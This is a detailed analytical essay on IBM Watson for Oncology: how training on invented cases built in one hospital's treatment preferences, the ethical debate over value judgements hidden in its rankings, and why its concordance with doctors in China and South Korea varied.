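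A doctor's consistency doesn't show whether their choices are right. *Learning Personalized Treatment Decisions in Precision Medicine* (2024) examines a measure used in *Defining Expertise*, the mutual information between treatments and outcomes, which is roughly how much you learn about one from knowing the other. This measure can be just as high for a doctor who always chooses the wrong treatment as for one who always chooses the right one, so the later paper prefers the word "bias" to "expertise".

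Experience is also limited in contested cases, because the more consistently a hospital chooses one treatment, the less its doctors can learn from their own patients about the alternative. Researchers who estimate a treatment's effect from patient records usually assume overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. The training hospital in the 100-patient example breaks that assumption, because it gives A to all 40 contested patients. Its doctors may have watched hundreds of people do well on A, but at their own hospital they have never seen how such patients do on B. They would have to rely on published results or on patients who come from elsewhere.

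Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine and biomedical data science, told STAT in 2018, when discussing how IBM presented Watson, that everybody was led to believe the system offered the consensus of all MSK's experts, when it was the consensus of "a small subset of the entire brain trust". He was not answering Seidman directly, but he raised a different problem that bears on the defence.

The vast experience Seidman cites is the whole hospital's, but very few people there labeled the cases. Whether that matters depends on how much MSK's doctors agree with each other. The sarcoma boards suggest that colleagues who decide together end up nearly unanimous. The 16 breast oncologists, who came from several hospitals and answered separately, disagreed widely. MSK could have measured agreement among its own doctors by asking a second group to label the same cases without seeing the first group's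 answers.

IBM's Norden suggested a way to keep MSK's opinions and answer much of the objection in the slides that criticised the training. The system could use standard guidelines adapted to each location as its basis, and MSK could label its own approaches. A doctor abroad would then know when the advice reflected the New York hospital's own preference, and could feel free to ignore it. STAT could not establish whether IBM took up this suggestion either.

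### The argument over hidden values

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, raised an objection that would apply even if every doctor at MSK agreed. She was defending shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose together and the patient's values help determine which treatment is best. She argued that Watson ranked the treatments before the patient's values came into it. She feared that doctors and patients would stop noticing that values were involved at all, and would think of the computer as "figuring out the right answer". She thought asking patients about a finished list was too late, and called for "value-flexible" systems that could rank treatments by each patient's own priorities.

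McDougall described Watson as ranking treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back. That fits poorly with reports that MSK's doctors sorted the treatments by their own judgement, though survival statistics may have set the order within a colour. If she was wrong, her argument gets stronger, because critics can dispute a stated goal directly but would first have to work out the goals behind MSK's labels from hundreds of coloured lists.

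In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci raised three objections to McDougall's argument. The first was that she had confused artificial intelligence with machine learning, which made Watson sound more threatening than it was. This objection barely weakens her argument, since a ranking can hide a value judgement whatever the software is called.

Di Nucci's second point was that machine learning is well suited to taking account of patients' differing values, more so than overworked oncologists are. Such software may be able to do this, and McDougall's call for value-flexible systems assumes that it can, but the product hospitals were buying did not. Di Nucci also hoped that the supposed neutrality of algorithms might reduce the pressure doctors put on patients. Watson was poorly suited to that because its trainers deliberately built in their own preferences.

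Di Nucci's third and best objection is that Watson gives advice, while the doctor and patient still make the decision. Human specialists have always given advice that leans one way, so it seems unfair to start worrying only when a computer does it. This is less reassuring at a hospital where doctors follow the system's advice nearly every time, because there the difference between advising and deciding is small.

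Di Nucci was more worried about this in later work. *Ethics of medical AI*, written with Jensen and Tupasela, describes a range of uses, from giving Watson very little say to giving it full control. It argues that a company that picks a goal such as disease-free survival makes one side of a live dispute the default. It also points out that a patient can at least challenge a doctor who says "It's my first choice", whereas "It's what Watson recommends" appeals to an authority who isn't in the room. This is close to McDougall's original worry. McDougall denied having predicted any catastrophe, and wrote in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

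Di Nucci had ended the first paper by warning that McDougall's remedy, including the patient's values in the program's calculation, may make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. In the nausea example, a patient who sees B ranked first could not tell whether B works better or the program had applied her own dislike of nausea. A designer could avoid this by showing the 24 months and the 20 months separately from the ranking, and letting the patient change the 0.7 to see whether the ranking changes. That is harder with a program trained on labels alone, because each label combines the doctor's forecast with the doctor's values.

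Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, moved the argument towards something researchers could measure. They borrowed the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between making a decision of one's own and being able to act on it. They argued that the way Watson presents its results might affect the first, and the way it produces its knowledge might affect the second. For a test, they turned to research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. Researchers in that field measure value-congruence, the extent to which a patient's choice fits what the patient says matters. A hospital could ask patients how they weigh longer life against side effects, let half of its doctors consult the program, and compare how often the chosen treatment fits the patients' answers in each group. If the fit is worse among patients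 whose doctors used the program, McDougall's worry is justified at that hospital.

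## Would real patient records have avoided the problem?

MSK told STAT in 2018 that the team had first trained Watson for Oncology on the hospital's historical patient cases, in 2014, and that IBM then decided synthetic cases would work better. MSK gave two reasons. Standards of care change quickly, so an old record may show a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. A record also shows only the treatment the patient received, whereas doctors who invent a case can mark several treatments as acceptable.

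Both problems are real, but solving them doesn't require invented patients. The team could have kept a real patient's attributes, ignored the old treatment and asked MSK's doctors to sort today's treatments into green, orange and red. This fails only if the record lacks a fact that now determines the treatment, such as a mutation that nobody tested for at the time.

MSK may also have had a practical reason to use invented cases, which come with complete, structured data. In November 2017 it made a deal with Cota, a company that turns patient records into data sets, to analyse its historical records. Its spokeswoman said the insights in medical records were often inaccessible because the data were unstructured and disjointed.

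Outside experts were divided over the invented patients. Jana Eggers, who ran the artificial intelligence company Nara Logics, asked, "Why do you do that when you have the real people?" Others thought hypothetical patients could train the system well if they resembled real ones. Jonathan Chen of Stanford wanted evidence that they did. MSK could have checked this by comparing how often each age group, cancer stage and other illness appeared in the invented cases and among its own patients.

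### Two faults with different cures

Chen's check would catch only one of the two problems a training set can have. The cases may be unrepresentative, for example because they include too few frail patients. The labels may also record the trainers' preferences when nobody knows which treatment is better.

The patients in a training set come from a distribution P(x), and their treatments come from the doctors' policy π(a | x). When doctors invent patients, they replace P(x) with their own idea of who comes to the clinic. Real records would restore P(x) for that hospital, but the treatments would still come from π. In the 100-patient example, the training hospital's records would show treatment A in all 40 contested cases, just as cases invented by its doctors would.

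Real patient records would have made the labels less dependent on any one doctor's quirks. Records contain the decisions of every doctor who treated the patients, whereas one or two trainers supplied the labels for each cancer in Watson. But the labels would still reflect any habit shared by the whole hospital.

Scientific American reported that after the 2017 bladder cancer session, the IBM and MSK team also planned to feed the system real MSK cases to reinforce its training through repetition. The patients would have been more realistic, but the system would still have learned MSK's preferences.

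### The Leeds abdominal-pain program

Doctors in Leeds compared real data with expert opinion in the early 1970s. Their program used Bayes's theorem to work out which of seven conditions was causing a patient's sudden abdominal pain. It needed figures for how common each condition was and how often each symptom accompanied it. The team took these from real patients, then tried replacing them with clinicians' estimates. Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program did significantly worse with the estimates.

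This supports Eggers, although estimating a frequency isn't the same as inventing a patient. A doctor who writes 100 cases has to decide how many will have each symptom, and can get the proportions wrong in the same way.

The Leeds program also had more reliable labels than a treatment program can get, because surgeons usually opened the abdomen and found out what was wrong. de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain*, tested the program on 304 patients and found it right in 91.8% of cases.

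The program was less accurate in wider use. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), its most probable diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of 5,739 cases across eight hospitals. The move beyond Leeds can't be blamed for the whole drop. Two of the eight hospitals were in Leeds, and by then the program was using data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Junior doctors examined the patients, whereas more experienced registrars had done so in the original study. Doctors also skipped the program when they thought the diagnosis was obvious, and including those cases raised its accuracy to over 70%.

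Still, Hasman describes two problems caused by moving the program. Doctors in different places understood the same terms differently, which could make the advice dangerous. Hospitals also had different referral policies, so each condition was more common in some hospitals than in others. Suppose a set of symptoms is four times as common in patients with appendicitis as in other patients with abdominal pain. If 30% of a hospital's patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, a patient with those symptoms has a 63% chance of having it. If only 10% do, the chance is 31%. A program that uses the first hospital's figures at the second will diagnose appendicitis too often, even if every record behind it is genuine and correctly labelled.

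The program was still useful. The first doctor to see each patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before the trial and 65.3% during it, though some of that improvement came from the structured form doctors filled in.

### A program that learned one tumour board's habits

*Computational prediction of multidisciplinary team decision-making for adjuvant breast cancer drug therapies* (Lin, Pokorny and colleagues, 2016) describes a later program from Sydney that learned from real treatment decisions. The researchers collected 1,065 cases of early breast cancer that one hospital's tumour board had discussed over eight years. In each case, the board had recommended each post-surgery drug treatment, advised against it or left it for discussion with the patient. The researchers tried ten kinds of learning algorithm, chose the best using two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest,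 repeating this 25 times.

They then compared the program with two guidelines, the American NCCN set and the one from the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), as predictors of the board's decisions. Sensitivity here is the share of the board's "yes" decisions that the method also made, and specificity is the same for "no". The results for chemotherapy depend on how one counts the "for discussion" cases:

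| "For discussion" counts as | Measure | Program | ESMO | NCCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Yes | Specificity | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| No | Sensitivity | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| No | Specificity | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The NCCN guideline recommended giving or considering chemotherapy for 92% of these patients. Counting "consider" as a yes therefore gives a specificity of only 0.12.

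The program had an unfair advantage because it was trained on this board's decisions, while the guidelines' writers had not studied the board. For hormone treatment and for trastuzumab, a drug that targets one type of breast cancer, the board mostly followed the guidelines, and the program predicted the board's decisions no better than the guidelines did. For chemotherapy, the two guidelines gave the same answer for only 30% of patients, and the program followed the board. This roughly fits the theory of institutional preference, which predicts that training on real records adds least when the guidelines agree and teaches the hospital's own habits when they don't.

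Lin and colleagues suspected that the board departed from the guidelines because of things the guidelines leave out, such as patients' wishes and the hospital's resources. But the program had no data on patients' wishes either. If those wishes had varied unpredictably from one woman to the next, it could not have predicted the board's decisions so well. The board probably had its own consistent threshold for chemotherapy, or else the recorded facts stood in for the missing ones. Age could easily do so, because older patients are more likely to be frail or to decline chemotherapy. In a separate analysis, each extra year of age cut the odds of a chemotherapy recommendation by 14%, or by nearly four-fifths over ten years.

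None of this shows whether the board was right. The researchers couldn't measure any survival benefit, because most women with early breast cancer live a long time and the study would have needed far more patients and years. They suggested that such a program could carry expertise to smaller or remote hospitals. Those hospitals would then get advice based on Sydney's threshold, just as Watson's customers got advice based on New York's. The researchers also noted that the method could combine decisions from several centres, which would at least stop one hospital from setting the threshold alone.

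### Learning from who survived

An alternative is to learn from what happened to patients instead of what their doctors chose. *Lung Cancer Assistant* (Sesen, Peake and colleagues, 2014) describes an Oxford team's attempt at this, a prototype with two separate parts. One applied 84 rules from British, European and American guidelines. The other was a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, which the team trained on England's national lung cancer audit. For each patient, the network estimated the chance of surviving a year under each treatment and recommended the treatment with the highest chance.

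The team compared both parts with the treatments that 4,020 patients had received. The guideline rules matched exactly for 57% of patients, and the survival network for 27%. When partial matches were counted, such as a recommendation of surgery plus chemotherapy for a patient who had surgery alone, the figures rose to 79% and 76%.

A low match with doctors isn't a fault in itself if the aim is to improve on their decisions. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* that the comparison was with treatments in the audit database, and that no tumour board reviewed the cases. The Oxford team itself called those treatments a "silver standard". Some mismatches favoured the rules. For patients with locally advanced cancer who had only had surgery, the rules recommended chemotherapy afterwards, as did every guideline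 the team used.

The network's mismatches were harder to defend. It recommended surgery, alone or with chemotherapy, for nearly every patient, regardless of how far the cancer had spread. It never recommended radiotherapy alone or chemotherapy alone.

Doctors don't choose treatments at random. Surgeons operate on people who are fit enough to survive the operation, and those people would tend to live longer on any treatment. Statisticians call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. The patient's good health can then be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. In the English audit, 81% of patients who had surgery followed by chemotherapy were alive after a year, compared with 33% of all patients, but much of that gap must come from who was offered the operation.

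With invented numbers, the effect can even reverse the right answer. Suppose surgery makes no difference to fit patients and harms frail ones:

| | Surgery: patients | Surgery: alive after a year | Radiotherapy: patients | Radiotherapy: alive after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 900 | 720 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Frail | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 350 (35%) |

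If the database doesn't record patients' fitness, the program can compare only the overall one-year survival rates, 74% with surgery and 35% without, so it recommends surgery to everybody. Frail patients who follow this advice lower their chance of surviving the year from 30% to 20%. With ten times as many records, the program would give the same wrong recommendation with higher statistical confidence.

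The Oxford database recorded general fitness, other illnesses and the stage of the cancer. The team also used a standard correction that removes the links from a patient's recorded condition to the choice of treatment. But such corrections can adjust only for facts in the database. *Bayesian Networks for Clinical Decision Support in Lung Cancer Care* (Sesen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2013) explains that the database lacked the details surgeons use to judge whether a patient can withstand an operation, such as how well the heart works. The network therefore couldn't identify which patients were suitable for surgery.

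Doctors also had aims other than survival, such as the patient's quality of life, but the network had no data on them. Tables of agreement rates, like those in the review by Wu and colleagues, make the network look like a worse version of the guideline rules, even though its designers gave it a different goal.

### Why large databases run out of patients

The audit held nearly 127,000 records, but two of the treatment plans, both of which gave chemotherapy before surgery, accounted for only 0.08% and 0.13% of them, or roughly 100 and 160 people. The database sorts patients into eight categories of stage and five levels of fitness, so each of the 40 combinations had, on average, about three or four people on each of these plans. Doctors gave the plans only in clinical trials, which tend to pick their patients carefully. The network still recommended them to a fairly large number of people.

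A study needs about 1,600 patients on each treatment, by the usual calculation, to reliably detect a rise in survival from 50% to 55%. If the result might differ between kinds of patient, the study needs that many of each kind on each treatment.

Outcomes also take time to observe. The Oxford team used one-year survival because the database had too little data on five-year survival. They concluded that the only systematic way around biased treatment patterns was to follow new patients for at least five years, ideally after assigning their treatments at random. Random assignment prevents a patient's health from influencing which treatment they get, but after five years doctors may have moved on to other drugs. MSK's complaint that old records reflect old standards applies even more strongly to records old enough to include long-term survival.

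Using software to generate artificial patients from real records doesn't solve this problem. The software can produce any number of patients, but any confounding its designers fail to remove from the records will carry over to them.

### MD Anderson's attempt to use its records

The English audit at least came as a table, although 32% of its data were missing. When Sesen and colleagues gave a program only a list of which boxes were blank, it still predicted survival fairly well, scoring 0.72 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The network given the actual data scored 0.81. Perhaps doctors order fewer tests for people who are dying. Whatever the reason, a program trained on real records learns about the habits of the people who filled them in.

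MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, one of IBM's first health care partners, had to start from doctors' notes when it used Watson technology to build its own treatment adviser, the Oncology Expert Advisor. Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT, in the investigation that Scientific American republished, that her team wanted Watson to extract facts from medical records and apply them to its recommendations. The team spent many hours on acronyms, shorthand, mistakes and each doctor's own way of writing, and Chin said that teaching Watson to cope with them was "a lot harder than anyone thought".

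Even a program that read records perfectly would have had data on too few patients. Chin called this a "showstopper". She wanted to find groups of patients who responded unusually well to a drug or suffered unusual side effects, but Watson had no network of hospitals to supply the data. She said a hospital might have 10,000 lung cancer patients, which was still not very many. The arithmetic supports her. If those 10,000 were divided evenly into 40 groups, and each group were split between two treatments, each treatment would have 125 patients per group, less than a tenth of the 1,600 in the calculation above.

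MD Anderson spent more than three years and $60 million on the project, much of it on outside consultants, and cancelled the partnership in February 2017. Chin had already left by then. A University of Texas audit found that the project under her leadership had broken several procurement rules.

IBM told BioWorld in 2017 that the audit was "not an assessment of the technology", and that the adviser had been almost 90% accurate even though the project had switched from leukaemia to lung cancer midway. IBM is right about the audit, because auditors who check contracts can't judge whether the advice was good. The accuracy figure is hard to assess without knowing what counted as a correct answer. IBM also said its relationship with MD Anderson was continuing, which conflicts with the STAT investigation's account of a cancelled partnership.

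IBM told STAT that it had developed Watson for Oncology separately from Chin's project, and that MSK's specialists had validated the product before hospitals used it. So the failure in Houston isn't evidence that Watson for Oncology gave bad advice. It also isn't a clean test of real records, because the project had other problems, including delays and alleged mismanagement. But it does show why a team under pressure to finish a product might prefer to invent patient cases.

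IBM later turned to Cota for some of the data that Chin had lacked. Cota could compare a patient with a private database of how doctors had treated others. The two companies had been working on a joint product since June 2017, and Norden, the IBM executive who criticised Watson's training, left to join Cota that August. In July 2018 he told STAT that a pilot at Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey had gone well and that the tool would highlight the treatments that had worked best for particular kinds of patient. A larger database would ease the shortage of patients, but a treatment could still appear to work best because doctors had given it to the healthiest people.

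## How often did doctors in other countries agree with the system, and why did they differ?

Hospitals could test Watson for Oncology without seeing MSK's training cases by comparing its advice with their own decisions. Doctors in China and South Korea did this most often. Of the 26 Watson studies in Wu and colleagues' July 2026 review, 13 are Chinese and 10 are Korean.

In most of the studies, researchers took the records of patients whose treatment the hospital had already chosen, and a doctor typed each patient's details into Watson. The researchers then looked up the colour Watson gave to the hospital's chosen treatment. Sometimes that treatment was not on Watson's list.

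The agreement rate is the share of patients whose treatment matched the system's advice. It depends heavily on whether matches include only green (recommended) options or also orange (for consideration) ones.

The table gives results from 12 of the studies. Most of the figures appear in the review. The last seven rows come from *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which tested Watson on 362 patients with seven kinds of cancer. A dash means that neither the review nor the study's abstract gives the figure.

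| Country | Cancer | Patients | "Recommended" alone | "For consideration" also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Gastric | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| South Korea | Gastric | 322 | 73.0% | 87.0% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 48.9% | 65.8% |
| South Korea | Prostate | 201 | 53.2% | 73.6% |
| South Korea | Lung | 405 | 92.4% | – |
| China | Breast, high-risk or metastatic | 1,977 | 56% | – |
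| China | Breast, chemotherapy decisions | 1,301 | 25.1% | 69.4% |
| China | Breast, metastatic | 102 | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| China | Lung, advanced | 165 | 3.0% | 73.3% |
| China | Gastric | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |
| China | Ovarian | 24 | – | 96% |
| China | Lung | 113 | – | just over 80% |
| China | Breast | 120 | – | just over 80% |
| China | Rectal | 24 | – | 74% |
| China | Colon | 25 | – | 64% |
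| China | Cervical | 14 | – | 64% |
| China | Gastric | 42 | – | 12% |

The review's text gives 23.2% as the lowest agreement rate, but its table lists 11.9% for the 42 gastric cancer patients in the last row. The original abstract confirms the lower figure, which is 5 of the 42 patients. The review's rates for breast, colon and cervical cancer (64.2%, 40% and 50%) are also lower than the abstract's, perhaps because the review counted only green as agreement for those three.

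An average doesn't show most of this variation. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* and found that doctors' choices matched a green treatment for 52.7% of 2,463 patients. The rate was 81.5% when orange treatments also counted, but that figure covers only 1,807 patients, 1,000 of them from India, where the Manipal studies reported high agreement.

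### Why gastric cancer scored low

Gastric (stomach) cancer had the lowest agreement in both the seven-cancer study and the pooled analysis. Compared with American doctors, doctors in East Asia treat it with a different drug and less radiotherapy.

The drug is S-1, a capsule that combines a precursor of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil with two substances that prolong its effect and reduce its side effects. Korean and Chinese doctors use it routinely, but the United States has not approved it, so doctors in New York had little reason to teach Watson about it.

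*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this mattered among 235 patients at the Qingdao university hospital from the seven-cancer study. The hospital's tumour board had given 55 of them S-1 with oxaliplatin, a combination Watson could not recommend. Watson could recommend oxaliplatin with capecitabine, a drug related to S-1. Counting the two combinations as equivalent raises agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%.

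Watson seldom advised against what the Qingdao doctors did. Of the 107 mismatches, 16 involved a treatment it marked red, and the other 91 involved a treatment missing from its list. In the seven-cancer study, every gastric mismatch involved a missing treatment. The 12% agreement rate therefore shows how few of the hospital's gastric treatments Watson listed, and is little evidence of whether those treatments were good.

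Tian and colleagues' higher figure also depends on excluding 63 patients who fell outside Watson's scope. If those patients count as disagreements, the rate drops from 54.5% to 43%. That is still well above 12%, perhaps because the later study used a newer version of the software, or because 42 patients is a small sample.

The other difference is in treatment after surgery. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology among Patients*, reviewed the 38 patients at Gil Medical Center in South Korea whose doctors had not followed Watson's first choice. Half of the disagreements were about treatment after surgery that had removed the cancer. Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation for 13 of these patients and capecitabine with oxaliplatin for the other 6. The Korean doctors preferred S-1 alone for all 19.

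Both sides may have been right about their own patients. In trials of surgery alone for advanced but operable gastric cancer, 20% to 30% of Western patients lived at least five years, compared with 60% to 70% of patients in East Asia. A doctor who expects most patients to survive with surgery alone has less reason to add radiation and its side effects. Tian and colleagues also mention cost and a shortage of suitable equipment in China.

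IBM similarly attributed low agreement on gastric cancer in an early test at Gil to different treatment guidelines, according to pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors*. But agreement on gastric cancer was higher in the Korean study of 322 patients, where 73% received a treatment that Watson marked green. The rate must therefore also depend on which patients and treatments a study includes.

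### A different professional judgement

Doctors sometimes disagreed with Watson even when both were following the same guidelines. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson with the tumour board at Gil for 69 candidates for chemotherapy, and checked both against the NCCN guidelines. The board's choices fitted the guidelines for 97.1% of patients and Watson's green choices for 88.4%, but the two matched for only 46.4%.

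The board departed from the American guidelines for two of the 69 patients and Watson for eight, so both stayed within them for at least 59. The board and Watson agreed on only 32 patients, so at least 27 of their 37 disagreements were between two treatments that the guidelines accept.

One such choice was between FOLFOX and FOLFIRI, two chemotherapy combinations that differ in one drug. Kim and colleagues describe them as similarly effective in rectal cancer that has spread, with mostly mild side effects. Watson ranked FOLFIRI higher. The researchers thought this kind of ranking came from Watson's training at MSK.

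In Nanjing, doctors and Watson disagreed about whether some women needed chemotherapy at all. *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy* found 392 disagreements among 1,121 women who had already had surgery. In 89 of them, Watson recommended chemotherapy for women who had received none. Nearly all of these women had cancers that respond to hormone treatment, and the doctors expected chemotherapy to do them little good, though one woman had refused it. Doctors who lack one drug can usually give another, so a shortage of drugs probably doesn't explain these cases. Watson also advised against chemotherapy for some women who had received it.

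In the largest study, *Artificial intelligence treatment decision support for complex breast cancer among oncologists* (2019), Xu, Sepulveda and colleagues divided 1,977 cases from a Chinese cancer database among ten oncologists, who chose treatments without seeing Watson's advice. Their choices matched Watson's recommended treatment 56% of the time. According to the review, the oncologists attributed 48% of the disagreements to their own clinical judgement.

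In both Chinese breast cancer studies, agreement was higher for cancers that leave doctors fewer options. Xu and colleagues found 71% agreement for triple-negative cancers, which do not respond to hormone treatment or drugs such as trastuzumab, and 48% for cancers that may respond to both. The Hospitalist reports that agreement was about 50% for first- and second-line treatment of metastatic disease. In Nanjing, agreement on treatment after surgery was 92.3% for stage III cancers, where the risk of relapse is high and chemotherapy is the obvious choice, and 50.8% for stage I.

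### A drug not approved or not paid for

Some disagreements arose because countries had approved different drugs. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared Watson's recommendations with the treatment of 165 patients with advanced lung cancer in Beijing. Eighteen had received icotinib and ten nedaplatin, which were approved in China but not in the United States, and Watson listed neither drug. When the researchers counted them as equivalent to two similar drugs on Watson's list, agreement rose from 73.3% to 90.3%. They cite an earlier Chinese lung cancer study in which the same kind of adjustment raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%.

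Watson also recommended drugs that Chinese doctors could not get. *Concordance between treatment recommendations provided by IBM Watson for Oncology* (2020) included 102 Chinese women with metastatic breast cancer, and for 74 of them the tumour board chose something other than Watson's green or orange treatments. By the review's percentages, about 30 of these disagreements arose because China had not yet approved CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that stop cancer cells dividing, and about four because patients declined a treatment their insurance did not cover. But about 32 were differences of judgement, in which Watson recommended a single chemotherapy drug and the board preferred a combination.

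It can be hard to tell whether doctors disagreed with Watson because of their own preferences or because of payment rules. Choi and colleagues attributed only 3 of the 38 disagreements they found at Gil to patients who refused a drug for financial reasons. They list 11 others as differences over chemotherapy for metastatic gastric cancers with HER2, the protein that trastuzumab targets. But elsewhere they say that Korean insurance did not cover the combinations Watson recommended for these patients. Doctors who never prescribe a treatment because insurance won't pay for it may come to think of the alternative as their preference.

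*Reasons for discordance in treatment approaches between oncology practice* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers 11 Chinese studies, nine of which gave at least one reason for disagreement. Restrictions on drugs came up in 77% of those nine, differences in treatment protocols in 33%, and the preferences of doctors or patients, including over cost, in 22%. Several of the researchers worked for IBM, which had an interest in blaming the drug supply rather than the advice. The percentages count studies, not patients, so a reason that affected one patient could count as much as one that affected a hundred. In the 1,977-patient study, availability explained only 19% of disagreements, with 11% arising because the treatment was unavailable in China and 8% because it was not among Watson's options.

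### Outdated advice

The Korean colorectal study of 656 patients shows how agreement can fall sharply while the software's advice stays the same. Wu and colleagues report that, for patients with metastatic disease, Korea's national insurance did not at first pay for biologic drugs such as bevacizumab, which hinders the growth of the blood vessels a tumour needs. Doctors mostly prescribed older chemotherapy without these drugs. Watson also favoured the older chemotherapy, and its advice matched the doctors' choice for 64.2% of patients.

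Then the insurance began to cover biologics, and doctors adopted them widely. Watson kept recommending the older treatments for patients treated after 2013, and agreement fell to 20.3%.

The original 64.2% agreement was therefore partly a coincidence. Korean doctors had been giving the treatment Watson recommended because their patients' insurance did not cover the newer one. A hospital that ran the test only on the earlier patients would have concluded that Watson suited its practice fairly well.

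Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to Watson's failure to keep up. That is probably right, but biologics were not new in 2013. A leading journal had published a trial of bevacizumab in metastatic colorectal cancer in 2004, and American doctors did not have to wait for Korean insurance to cover them. Kim and colleagues noticed the same pattern in a version of Watson that Gil used in 2016 and 2017, which preferred older treatments to those with bevacizumab. It also rated the evidence for another biologic combination as weak, although doctors often recommended it. The trainers may have neglected these cases or doubted the drugs, and an agreement rate can't show which.

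Watson recommended CMF, a three-drug chemotherapy combination with results first reported in 1976, for many of the Nanjing breast cancer patients, although the hospital had not used it for years. The Nanjing researchers cite a trial that found no difference between CMF and a later combination, AC, in women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, so CMF was defensible for those women. But they also cite a 2012 analysis of many trials in which another combination, FEC, reduced deaths from breast cancer by about 22% compared with CMF, which makes recommending CMF over FEC harder to defend.

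In the 1,977-patient study, the doctors attributed 33% of the disagreements, roughly 290 patients, to Watson's advice being inconsistent with the NCCN guidelines. A separate comparison supports their explanation, which could otherwise be put down to a temptation to blame the computer. Their own choices followed the guidelines in 96% of cases, and Watson's in 82%. Some of Watson's advice may have been correct under an earlier version of the guidelines, and in other cases MSK's doctors may have deliberately departed from them.

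Doctors' choices can also look outdated when they are compared with advice from a later version of the system. Yao and colleagues entered patients treated between 2014 and 2018 into a version of Watson from May 2019. By then it recommended immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the cancer, but Chinese regulators had not approved those drugs when most of the patients needed them. This is largely why only 5 of the 165 patients had received a treatment that Watson marked green.

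### Facts about the patient

Agreement was often lower for older patients. Among the Nanjing women who had had surgery, it was 69.8% for those aged 40 or under and 43.9% for those over 70. In Beijing, nine lung cancer patients received one chemotherapy drug instead of the two Watson recommended. Some were around 80, and their doctors feared they could not tolerate platinum drugs, which are hard on the body.

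Watson had these patients' ages, so missing information can't fully explain the disagreements. It weighed age differently than the doctors did, and was sometimes more cautious. In the Korean colorectal study by Kim and colleagues, Watson avoided oxaliplatin for patients over 70 because the drug can damage nerves, and the researchers gave this as one reason it disagreed with the board.

Other disagreements arose from facts that Watson lacked or did not use. A 54-year-old woman in Beijing had a lung tumour that a surgeon would normally remove, but she had just recovered from severe pneumonia and could not have survived the operation, so she had chemotherapy instead. At Gil, a patient with recurrent gastric cancer had earlier responded well to FOLFOX, so the doctors chose it again, while Watson recommended two different drugs. Three other patients there wanted to join a clinical trial.

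Where patients live may also affect agreement. In a Chinese study of 246 women with cervical cancer, the odds of agreement were 36% lower for women registered in rural areas, after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The review gives no reason for this, but money and distance are plausible ones.

The lowest agreement rate in the review, 23.2%, comes from 95 Korean breast cancer patients and was partly due to a missing test result. When the researchers added results from a test of which genes were active in the tumour (a gene expression assay), Watson's specificity, presumably for decisions against chemotherapy, rose from 21.4% to 80%. A similar test also reduced disagreement in the study by Licata and colleagues.

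### Which disagreements point to institutional preference

Disagreements caused by institutional preference would remain even if both hospitals had the same drugs, insurance and patient information, and were deciding on the same day. Most of the disagreements over icotinib, nedaplatin and CDK4/6 inhibitors would disappear under those conditions, as would the one over the woman with pneumonia. The Korean disagreement over biologics probably would too, unless MSK's trainers doubted the drugs.

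Watson's list left out S-1 because of where its trainers worked, and this affected the advice that Asian patients received. But MSK's doctors had not chosen capecitabine over S-1, because they could not prescribe S-1. The choice of radiation after gastric surgery is closer to a real preference, though it may be common among American hospitals rather than specific to MSK. The Korean and Chinese studies can't show which it is, because they did not compare Watson with other American hospitals.

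In at least 27 of the colorectal disagreements, the American NCCN guidelines allowed both treatments. These cases are better evidence of a preference specific to MSK, because something other than the guidelines must have led the system to rank one treatment above the other, most likely MSK's training. Some of these disagreements may still have had other causes, such as the patient's age or Korean insurance rules.

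Advice that contradicts the guidelines is weaker evidence of one hospital's preferences. If the guidelines reject a treatment because trials have shown another to be better, recommending the rejected treatment is a mistake or a sign of slow updating.

Xu and colleagues' oncologists attributed 48% of their disagreements with Watson to clinical judgement, which comes to about 21% of all their patients. This roughly indicates how often preference mattered in that study, but the preference could have been the individual doctor's. Only one oncologist judged each case, and agreement with Watson was 68% among the junior doctors, 54% among the chief physicians and 49% among those in between. The juniors followed the NCCN guidelines less often than their seniors did, so closer adherence to the guidelines does not explain their higher agreement with Watson.

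Local doctors have their own habits too. Before 2017, doctors in Nanjing commonly prescribed FEC, which Watson never recommended, while Watson often recommended CMF, which they never used. An agreement rate doesn't show which of the two differs from practice at other hospitals.

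## What does a high agreement rate prove?

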